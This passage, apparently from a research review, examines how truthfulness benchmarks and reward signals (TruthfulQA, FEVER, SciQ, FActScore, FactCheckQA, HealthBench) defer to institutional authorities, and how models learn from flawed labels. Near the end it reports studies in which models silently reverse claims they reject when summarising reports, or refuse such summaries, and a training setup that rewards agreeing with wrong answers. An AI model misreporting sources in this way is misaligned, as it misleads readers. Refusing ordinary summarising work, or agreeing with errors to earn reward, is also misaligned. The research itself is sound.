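Some evidence suggests that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the models' internal activity. The best probe closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts in how well its scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and 75% on questions harder than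 those used to train it. So training a model to give Bob's answers need not remove the right ones from its internal activity. But this probe was trained on labels, so a developer who takes those labels from the same mistaken authority faces the original problem again.

Most of the proposals above assume perfect labels. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues explain that an inductive bias towards the translator would allow for some mistakes. If the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, for instance, they think training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The 3% rate in the worked example is 300 times higher than one in 10,000. They suggest penalising only answers that people are sure are wrong, using an AI critic to point out reasons for doubt, and rechecking the few examples that most affect the result. These steps could turn the top row of the table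 into the second row, but only if someone doubts the label. People may not doubt a label that an institution states confidently, as the WHO did when it introduced its denial of airborne spread with the word "FACT" in capitals.

### When a learner outdoes its teacher

A model can be more accurate than its labels if the errors in those labels are unsystematic. Independent mistakes largely cancel out in a majority vote, as with the 101 judges in the jury theorem, but mistakes copied from one source do not.

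A model can do something similar without anyone counting votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model can outperform a teacher whose only fault is that it sometimes answers at random. If a teacher knows which of ten answers is right but picks at random half of the time, the right answer appears 55% of the time and each wrong one 5%. A model that learns these frequencies and always gives the most probable answer is always right. If the teacher instead gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time, this procedure makes the model wrong every time.

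Zhang and colleagues also trained models on records of human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less diverse data.

Averaging can produce correct answers even when most individual statements are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of them. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact agreed on it while the others gave varied wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. A model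 can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because specialists then outnumber non-specialists among those writing on their subject. A dataset loses this advantage when all its labels on a disease come from one agency.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

OpenAI tested how far a capable model can rise above a poor teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

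PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. They favour the explanation that the strong model can already do the task, and the weak labels only need to indicate which task it is.

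The results were much worse for reward models, which truthfulness training often relies on. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Larger students copied fewer, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the method look better than it is. Large models may be bad at imitating small models' odd mistakes, but future models will probably be good at imitating people.

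To see how much this matters, they compared different kinds of errors at the same label accuracy. The student often kept improving throughout training when they flipped labels at random, but it quickly learned the errors when they flipped the labels of the longest questions. In another test, they gave the supervisor only some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and the student did little better than the supervisor. When they added random noise to those labels, the student averaged out the noise and recovered to about the level of the supervisor without noise, but it kept the systematic errors.

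"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" made the weak model trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's answer as the writer's opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the extra confidence term, it fell to 0.046, from around 0.8. An institution's published position resembles this case, since a model that has seen it many times in training can reproduce it even when the question doesn't include it.

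### What later work found

Later studies narrowed the conditions under which students outperform their weak teachers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on the teacher's quality, and recommends stopping training before the student fits the teacher's labels too closely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervision works much less well when the data differ from the teacher's training data, sometimes leaving the student worse than its teacher. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that if a learner combines biased weak labels with other biased data, more data will not generally bring it to the true answer.

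Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that pick up misleading patterns because some groups are rare in their training data. To fix failures, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident. This improved results on their benchmarks, but it could reinforce an institutional error that the student has learned to repeat confidently.

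Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of which errors survive, for learners simple enough to analyse. In the basic case, the student's mean squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖²

Here e is the teacher's error, Pe is the part of it that the student can represent, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of Pe and filters out the rest. In one example, two teachers with the same average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. A language model can represent the claim that a virus is not airborne, so it would not filter out that error in this way. However, the formula covers only linear learners, and a large model may not adopt a false claim for other reasons, such as a conflict with what it has already learned.

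Li and Cai also prove a version of the underdetermination argument. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same predictions from two teachers, but different true answers. A student of the first teacher does better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Unlimited unlabelled data cannot tell the worlds apart, and disagreements between the teachers cannot reveal an error they share. Correct labels can do both, and choosing between the teachers may take relatively few of them, because the number needed depends on what remains unresolved between the teachers, not on the student's size.

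Another approach is to tell the model what is wrong with its labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's preference for simple rules may correct some errors in feedback, but that the model will fit systematic errors when a simple bad habit earns a lot of reward. They trained a model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, using a reward that also favored agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When prompts after training described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept the habit of agreeing. The method needs an accurate description of the evaluator's fault, which nobody can write for an unsuspected institutional error.

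### Why institutional errors are the hard case

Institutional errors are systematic. Fact-checkers, health sites and raters copy them, so combining their judgments does not remove them. One error also tends to affect many related questions. A labeller who believes that a disease spreads only through droplets and surfaces may also mislabel answers about masks, ventilation and safe distances, and these wrong labels make one another look more plausible. Because the institution publishes its view, a model can easily predict it.

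Replacing the labellers may not help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people check the work of more capable AI systems. AI labellers may be even less independent of one another. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training could make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

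Even so, a model may not learn the error. The pretraining text may contain strong evidence against the official position, and if the model has learned the relevant physics, the truth may be easier to represent than a list of official exceptions to it. The weak-to-strong results on language tasks show that prior knowledge of this kind can overcome many bad labels. But more capable models are also better at predicting what institutions say, so theory alone does not settle which rule models will learn as they grow. To find out, researchers have to test models on questions like the 30 in the example and establish the true answers without relying on the authority in question.

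## How truthfulness datasets decide what counts as true

The main truthfulness datasets were built to catch popular errors or invented details, and a good reference work is usually accurate enough for that. They were not meant to separate fact-tracking from deference. But researchers have since trained reward models on three of them, TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ, so whoever decided the labels also decided which answers earn a reward.

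### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 short questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They started with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about GPT-3's errors to write another 380, which they did not test on it.

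This procedure finds questions that a model imitating web text gets wrong, but it does not look for ones that experts or official bodies get wrong. In a typical item, the false answer is a superstition and a reference work supports the true one.

TruthfulQA defines truth strictly, as correspondence with reality. A claim counts as true only if it "describes the literal truth about the real world", so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it. But Lin and colleagues also compare their standard to the one used for scientific articles or Wikipedia. In practice, they took the true answers directly from Wikipedia or another source, and they list a supporting source for every question. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true answers include that it was cremated and that it was interred in Glendale, California. Some of the false answers came from web searches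 for misconceptions, which turned up theories that Disney is frozen or lies under a theme park ride.

If the source repeats an official mistake, the dataset's definition of truth and its labeling procedure give different labels, and a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

Two outside researchers checked the dataset. One saw 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and disagreed with the label on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. Lin and colleagues suspected that many of these disagreements were slips by the checkers, who spent less than two minutes per question. They estimated that people who read the instructions would disagree with 2–6% of their judgments. They then reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous, and the estimate doesn't count any improvement from this.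 The check is good evidence that the labels match what a careful reader finds online, but it does little to test whether the online sources are right, because someone with two minutes and a browser will usually consult the same ones. Separately, the answer options have wording flaws that help a program guess the label.

Lin and colleagues also scored the models' answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They assigned each answer one of 13 descriptions, each with a fixed score, and counted the answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5. "No comment" gets full marks because it asserts nothing false, so a model that gave only that answer would be rated perfectly truthful. They therefore also scored how informative the answers were. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87%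 for the human participant.

When a label is wrong, a model that doubts the source can avoid a penalty under these rules by declining to answer, but it gains nothing by being right. Hedging doesn't help either. For a question about how much of the brain people use, the scoring guide gives 0.2 to the answer "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%." That answer deserves a low score, but a cautious, well-founded objection to a mistaken reference answer would probably get the same score.

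Because human scoring is slow, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-3 on about 22,400 labelled answers to act as a judge. It matched human labels 90–96% of the time on models it had not been trained on. It was less reliable on long or qualified answers, and rejected a correct explanation of why astronauts float even though Earth's gravity reaches the space station. Such a judge applies its makers' decisions, including any mistakes, to answers no person has read.

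### Labels copied from a text

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) labelled the 185,445 claims in *FEVER* as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, according to how each claim relates to Wikipedia. They deliberately avoided the words "true" and "false", explaining that they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions to about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one country for another. Their instructions warned that some of the text might be inaccurate and added, "It is not your job to fact check the information". A second group searched Wikipedia for sentences that supported or refuted each claim. These annotators had to set aside their own knowledge, so even someone who knew that Wikipedia was wrong had to label the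 claim according to Wikipedia.

The team preferred caution where the text left room for doubt. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so the right label was NotEnoughInfo. A less careful example in the guidelines treats "Water occurs artificially" as refuted by a sentence saying that water also occurs in nature as snow and glaciers, although burning hydrogen produces water too.

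Thorne and colleagues left out the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous. When five people labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also checked 227 examples and found only four labels that broke the guidelines. These figures suggest the labels reflect Wikipedia fairly faithfully. But a developer who trains a model to treat Supported as true and Refuted as false discards the distinction Thorne and colleagues carefully drew between what Wikipedia supports and what is true.

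In SciQ, the authority is a school textbook. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, collected 28 textbooks in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, from elementary level to introductory college courses. They showed crowd workers three paragraphs at a time and asked them to choose one and write a question whose answer was clear from it. A second worker added wrong options and could reject the question, for instance if its answer was false or it was unrelated to science. About 92.8% of the questions passed this check, and the final dataset has 13,679 questions.

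The second worker offers a little protection against textbook errors, but Welbl and colleagues note that crowd workers cannot be expected to be experts in the subject. One of their example questions is which kind of radioactive decay is least dangerous. The listed answer is alpha decay, which matches the paragraph the question was based on. This is right for a source outside the body, because skin stops alpha particles. If someone inhales the source, alpha particles do more damage than beta or gamma rays for the same absorbed energy. A model that chose another option for this reason would be marked wrong.

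Welbl and colleagues also selected paragraphs in a way that favours confident statements. Their filter kept paragraphs with enough simple declarative sentences, not counting those with modal verbs such as "may" or "might". This makes for clear exam questions, but it selects against passages where textbook writers express doubt.

### Scoring long answers against Wikipedia and the web

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split such answers into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and computed:

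FActScore = atomic facts the source supports / all atomic facts in the answer

A model's overall score is its average over the questions it does not decline. Min and colleagues argue that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider trustworthy, and they do not claim to measure truth in general. Their definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well, so they dealt with disputed questions mainly by picking a subject with few of them.

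PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, scored only 71.5%, so Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Seven conflicted with a Wikipedia page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something that should have been there if the claim were true. For example, the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity counted as an error because his page mentioned no donations. Three of the 30 were annotators' mistakes.

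In one of the 30 cases, Wikipedia was wrong. A table on the page of the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala correctly listed one award for directing *Kick*, but the text mentioned several, and PerplexityAI had repeated the text. The annotators could notice the error because the page contradicted itself. The sample contained only claims marked unsupported, so it can't show how often errors in Wikipedia distort the score. A claim that matched a consistent error in Wikipedia would have been marked supported, and nobody checked those claims.

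In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) turned this measure into a training signal. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and used DPO to train the model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Their prompts covered 355 well-known people and 200 medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. The resulting error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, which was trained on ordinary human preferences.

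Wikipedia also determined what counted as an error in those results. Under its rules, editors of medical articles should rely on review articles and on guidelines from major medical bodies. A model can therefore be rewarded for accuracy because a fact-checking program matched its medical answer to a health agency's statement that a volunteer editor had added to Wikipedia.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version without reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and scored the claim by the share that gave the most common answer. This avoids relying on Wikipedia but rewards the answers the model gives most consistently, which can include an institutional mistake that its pretraining text often repeats.

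More recent methods often search the web instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward that scores a whole answer 1 if a verifier model finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues call this reward a proxy for factual correctness. They collected up to ten pages per prompt through Google Search and discarded prompts with fewer than three. Their method reduced invented claims in long answers by 39.3%, without the loss of quality they saw with a graded reward. *Only Say What You Know* later used the same whole-answer check for comparison.

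A claim that the documents do not mention lowers a FActScore but is not penalized under Chen and colleagues' rule. Their rule is harsher on disputed questions. If two retrieved pages contradict each other, any definite answer contradicts one of them, so a strict verifier would give 0 to an answer that takes either side and 1 to an answer that avoids the point.

Searching is also slow. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a popular checking method can take several minutes per answer. Checking against a fixed reference text is faster, and researchers still do it. *It's All Training* (2026) scores models on what they write about subjects with Wikipedia articles. Another model acts as judge and compares each claim with the matching article. The judge may label a claim inconclusive, but inconclusive claims still count in the total, which lowers the score.

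### FactCheckQA

Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) were unusually open about what the labels in their Google dataset measure. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, they named their target "trusted source alignment", a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a question is uncertain or controversial. They drew it as a region that mostly overlaps with truthfulness but extends slightly beyond it, because "even trusted publishers make mistakes".

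FactCheckQA, a dataset by Bashlovkina and colleagues, contains 20,871 English claims. The labels come from fact-checkers that had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which assesses its signatories every year for non-partisanship and openness about their sources, funding and methods. The researchers removed claims that depend on a missing picture or video, and used word-matching rules to sort the verdicts. They labelled 12,515 claims false (60%) and 1,710 true (8%). The remaining 6,646 (32%) went into a separate set for verdicts that were neither, such as mixtures of truth and falsehood, satire and outdated claims.

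Some verdicts rely on a statement from another institution. The paper's sample entry is the claim that scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid, which an Indian site rated false in an article headed "Here's what RBI says". The RBI is the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, and deferring to it is appropriate here because it has a say in which notes are valid. A health agency has no such say in how a virus spreads, but a verdict that relies on one looks the same in the data.

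To test a model, Bashlovkina and colleagues gave it the date of the verdict and the fact-checker's country, then asked whether the claim was true. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims a model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. In 2023 they tested three sizes of PaLM-2, then Google's main language model:

| PaLM-2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
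|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| S | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| L | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

The smallest model rejected almost every claim. Because 88% of the claims with a clear verdict are false, it would have scored about 85% on ordinary accuracy, ahead of the largest model's 78%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, but its rise from 0.51 to 0.80 is equally consistent with a model knowing more about the world and with it having learned more of what fact-checkers write. Bashlovkina and colleagues did not try to distinguish these explanations, and say that for their purpose it does not matter whether a model reasons its way to a verdict or remembers it.

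The wording of the question also changed the score a great deal. When "I saw something today that claimed" came before each claim, the S model rejected 44% of the true ones. When asked to write a short article about each claim, it agreed with 98% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Its accuracy on true claims about capital cities stayed near 100% whatever the wording, so phrasing seems to matter more where the model's knowledge is weaker.

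A claim can be true in one year and false in the next, so dating the question specifies which year the answer should apply to. A less obvious effect is that if a fact-checker's verdict reflected a mistaken view held at the time, the model must still match that verdict to be marked correct, even if its training data includes the later correction. Bashlovkina and colleagues also admit that trusted sources would ideally be chosen by a consensus of publishers rather than through one organisation's certificate.

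Critics of TruthfulQA object that its researchers wrote the statements themselves and non-experts labelled them, so common sense can resolve any controversy. This is a little unfair, because every item in the dataset has a published source. Fact-checkers do handle harder claims, but a trusted publisher is also more likely to be wrong about those.

### How far fact-checkers agree

If fact-checkers often disagreed, a claim's label would depend on which of them reviewed it. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that the two rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on middle ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false".

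*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found closer agreement, using more data. Among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, only one pair of verdicts conflicted after allowing for small differences between the rating scales. The two studies are compatible if most disagreement is about degree. In that case, a dataset that keeps only clear verdicts, as the main part of FactCheckQA does, removes most of the disagreement.

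High agreement makes the labels consistent but doesn't make them independent, since two fact-checkers may have asked the same agency.

### Instructions to human raters

Developers who use human feedback also have to tell raters what truth means. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes the rater instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. They do not make any particular authority the standard, so the ratings depended heavily on what the roughly 40 contractors knew or looked up. Raters put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

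*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that searches the web and quotes passages to support its answers. Raters judged accuracy largely by whether the quoted passages supported the claims, so they didn't have to research each subject themselves. This method also made their ratings depend on which sources they trusted.

Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* tell the people who assess search results that pages on health, finance and other high-stakes subjects should be consistent with well-established expert consensus. These ratings evaluate a search engine, not a chatbot, but the instruction is an example of deference written into a quality standard. It refers to experts, not officials, and only to well-established consensus, so a rater who followed it closely in 2020 would have had reason to hesitate when judging claims about airborne spread of COVID-19.

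### When physicians write the labels

Health benchmarks often use doctors as the authority. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations. For each one, physicians from a group of 262 wrote a list of what a good answer should include or avoid, and a model checks answers against the list. A smaller version keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. Other medical test sets take their labels from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the trials of a treatment and change as new trials appear.

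Physicians can judge things an encyclopedia doesn't cover, such as whether a patient needs an ambulance or whether an answer leaves out a dangerous interaction. Requiring several physicians to agree filters out individual mistakes, but not errors the profession shares, such as the old belief that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. A stricter agreement requirement also makes it less likely that a dissenting physician's criterion will be kept.

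### Guarding a truth standard against capture

Besides the danger of an honest mistake by an encyclopedia, someone could deliberately take control of the labels. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, proposes that society hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could reasonably have recognised as too likely to be false. Someone would have to judge such statements, and the paper warns that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda.

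A captured standard of truth could outlast the people who captured it. If someone in a politicised field appoints sympathetic judges, whether people or AI systems, later judgments could rely on the earlier ones as precedent, or on AI systems that the earlier judges approved. Truthfulness datasets already allow something similar on a small scale, because developers train automatic judges on existing labels and use those judges to score new models.

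Evans and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- **Allow dissent with caveats.** An AI system could state that the official evaluators would probably call a claim false, and then explain why it thinks the evidence supports it. They regard a ban on expressing some opinion, whatever the caveats, as a warning sign.
- **Rely on evidence over precedent.** Evaluators would mark many judgments as provisional, keep reviewing them, and reverse penalties if a statement turned out to be true.
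- **Hear the other side.** The AI system and the people responsible for it could present evidence for the disputed statement, and evaluators would publish as much of the exchange as possible.
- **Spread the power to judge.** Several separate bodies could evaluate truthfulness, or a decentralised system could do it, along the lines of Wikipedia or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

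They point out weaknesses in their own proposals. Having more evaluators makes it harder for one group to control them all but easier to control at least one. Permission to dissent with caveats could lead AI systems to hedge everything, although they expect users to prefer systems that don't. On questions that evaluators cannot settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they would penalise only overconfident answers. They count a question as settled mainly when the vast majority of people who have investigated it thoroughly agree. So they too rely on agreement, but among people who have examined the evidence, which is a better basis than official status.

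The datasets offer few of these protections. Many editors constantly revise Wikipedia, but a dataset that uses a copy from June 2017 misses later corrections. None of the scoring rules described here gives a model credit for a sound argument against the reference answer. The table lists who decides what is true in each case, and whether an item could reveal that this authority is wrong.

| Dataset or training signal | Who decides what is true | Could an item show the authority wrong? |
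|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Lin and colleagues, from Wikipedia and other published sources | It can show popular belief wrong, but not the listed source |
| FEVER | Annotators reading Wikipedia | No, because the labels only report what Wikipedia supports |
| SciQ | Crowd workers reading textbooks | No, though a second worker could reject a question with a false answer |
| FActScore | Annotators or a model reading Wikipedia | Only where Wikipedia contradicts itself |
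| Wikipedia-scored training by Tian and colleagues | A model comparing claims with Wikipedia | No |
| Confidence-scored training by Tian and colleagues | A model's own most common answer | No, if pretraining taught the model the authority's error |
| Web-search reward of Chen and colleagues | A model reading pages from Google Search | No, though conflicting pages may reveal a dispute |
| InstructGPT ratings | Hired contractors | Only if a contractor happens to know better |
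| FactCheckQA | Fact-checkers certified by the IFCN | It can show a politician or an agency wrong, but not the fact-checker |
| HealthBench | Physicians | No, if the physicians share the error |

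## Whether models learn a habit of debunking

Many of the true answers in TruthfulQA are corrections, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine". A model trained on them may learn the facts, or it may learn to say "no" whenever a claim sounds like a myth. Both lead to the same answer on most questions about myths, where "no" is correct, but to different answers on true claims that sound false.

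### Wording that gives the answer away

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA for free-form answers, but many researchers use a multiple-choice version. In January 2025, Alex Turner, then working on a project at Google DeepMind, described two tricks for finding the right option without seeing the question. The first is to rule out any option that implies another. "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" implies "Yes, water can be turned into wine", so it can't be the only correct answer. The second is to pick the odd one out. For a question about what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake, five of the six options involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love, and the sixth is that nothing happens.

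Turner calculated that a simple decision tree combining the two tricks could score 79.6% on a sample of 256 questions, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its release. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in Turner's original version of the first trick, so the 79.6% may be slightly too high. In practice, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the tricks without being shown the questions.

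Lin and colleagues responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer to each question, with similar format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the old version. The researchers took this as a sign that models had not been using the tricks much, since the extra options in the old version would otherwise have helped. In any case, picking the odd one out only works on a multiple-choice test, so a model that learned to do it would not start correcting people elsewhere.

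A preference for answers that begin with "no" could carry over to ordinary conversation. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues found in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) that 25% of the true answers in the two-choice version open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Someone who always chose the answer that opens with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would be right about 60% of the time.

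Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface cues: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, the length of its words and their variety. The classifier was not given the questions, but it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the role of negation, because a question about a misconception often calls for a negative answer.

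Other datasets have different surface cues. HaluEval pairs accurate answers, which average 2.3 words, with invented ones, which average 11.2. Turner's collaborator Mark Kurzeja found that length alone identifies 93.3% of them correctly. In FEVER, negation is again the strongest cue, but there it probably indicates a false claim, because annotators made many false claims by negating true ones. A model trained on all three datasets would get conflicting style cues. Truth labels therefore favour debunking in datasets of corrected myths, but not in general.

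To see whether a classifier trained on TruthfulQA relies on its wording, Namjoo and colleagues created 131 new pairs of answers about common misconceptions, with the cues reversed. The false answer opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, while the true one was a plain positive statement. They then built nine classifiers, each using a different model's internal representation of the text. They trained each one on all 790 pairs in the two-choice version, and again on 476 pairs they had selected to make the six cues nearly useless. Five of the nine did significantly better on the reversed pairs after the second kind of training:

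| Model behind the classifier | Accuracy after training on all 790 pairs | Accuracy after training on the 476 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

After training on the full dataset, four of these classifiers scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to choose the false answer, most likely because it sounded like a correction. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs brought no similar gain. On ordinary factual questions, the selection made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers.

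These are small classifiers, and the underlying models did not change during training. But researchers have also trained reward models on TruthfulQA, and a reward model with the same fault would give a chatbot higher scores for sounding like a debunker.

### How models summarise claims they reject

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested how models report claims that the models believe to be false. They wrote 940 pairs of short reports, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two reports in a pair differ only in that claim. For example, the conclusion in one report is that infants should sleep on their backs, and in the other it is that they should sleep on their stomachs.

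The researchers asked models to summarise each report, and used another model to judge whether the summary stated the claim as the report did. A summary also passed if it stated the claim and added a clearly separate note that the claim might be wrong. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched the majority of five human raters on all 100 examples they checked. The main measure is the difference between two pass rates:

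gap = faithful summaries of claims the model accepts (%) − faithful summaries of claims it rejects (%)

All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 percentage points for an early version of the open model Tulu-3 8B to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Preference optimisation (DPO) made the gap much larger. Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 4.2 points after fine-tuning on example answers, 31.2 after DPO, and 31.4 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. On health misinformation, science misinformation and stereotypes, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9% with DPO. A reader would think the study had found the opposite of what the report said. Hedging, which a reader could at least notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

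The models treated some false claims differently from others. The table shows the share of rejected claims that each model summarised faithfully. The last column covers contested questions, on which models usually take no firm position.

| Model | Plain facts | Health and science misinformation | Stereotypes | Mathematics | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 55.8% | 46.2% | 32.6% | 81.1% | 94.1% |
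| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 86.7% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8% | 76.9% | 68.1% | 86.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 64.3% | 98.4% |

About two-thirds of Claude Sonnet's unfaithful summaries concerned stereotypes, such as the claim that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous. Across health, science and stereotypes, it refused to summarise 46.6% of the reports and silently reversed only 1.3%. Refusing to repeat a stereotype probably stems more from training against harmful content than from truth labels. Claude Sonnet was more faithful than the other three models on health and science misinformation, where one would expect a debunking habit to be strongest.

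Zahraei and colleagues tested the role of safety training by repeating Tulu-3's training on an 8-billion-parameter model without the examples that another model had identified as safety-related. After DPO, the gap on health, science and stereotypes fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so most of it remained. The gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

Part of the cause may be a reward model that scores true statements higher even when the task is to report a false one. Zahraei and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 reward model pairs of responses written from templates, one faithful to the report and one not. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions but in only 23.1% on plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The evidence is less clear for health, science and stereotypes, where the model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6%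 of the template pairs but showed no significant preference between faithful and unfaithful summaries written by models.

Changing which answers DPO rewards can reduce the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues retrained Tulu-3 8B on pairs that marked the faithful summary as better, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether this made the model less safe or less capable.

A summary that corrects a false report is unfaithful to the report, but its statements may be truer. A reward that compares each statement with Wikipedia, like the one Tian and colleagues used, could therefore encourage such corrections. Zahraei and colleagues studied general preference training, so their results don't show how much truth labels contribute. Their results also don't show whether models learned facts or deference, because the health and science claims that the models rejected contradict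 both the evidence and the experts.

Zahraei and colleagues' results also count against an indiscriminate habit of debunking. When asked simply to summarise, every model faithfully reported at least 94% of the claims it accepted. But when they prompted models to reason first, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 99.0% to 42.4%, while no other model's fell below 86%. They attribute the drop to suspicion of correct but counterintuitive statements. Claude Sonnet often described the reports as parodies or thought experiments.

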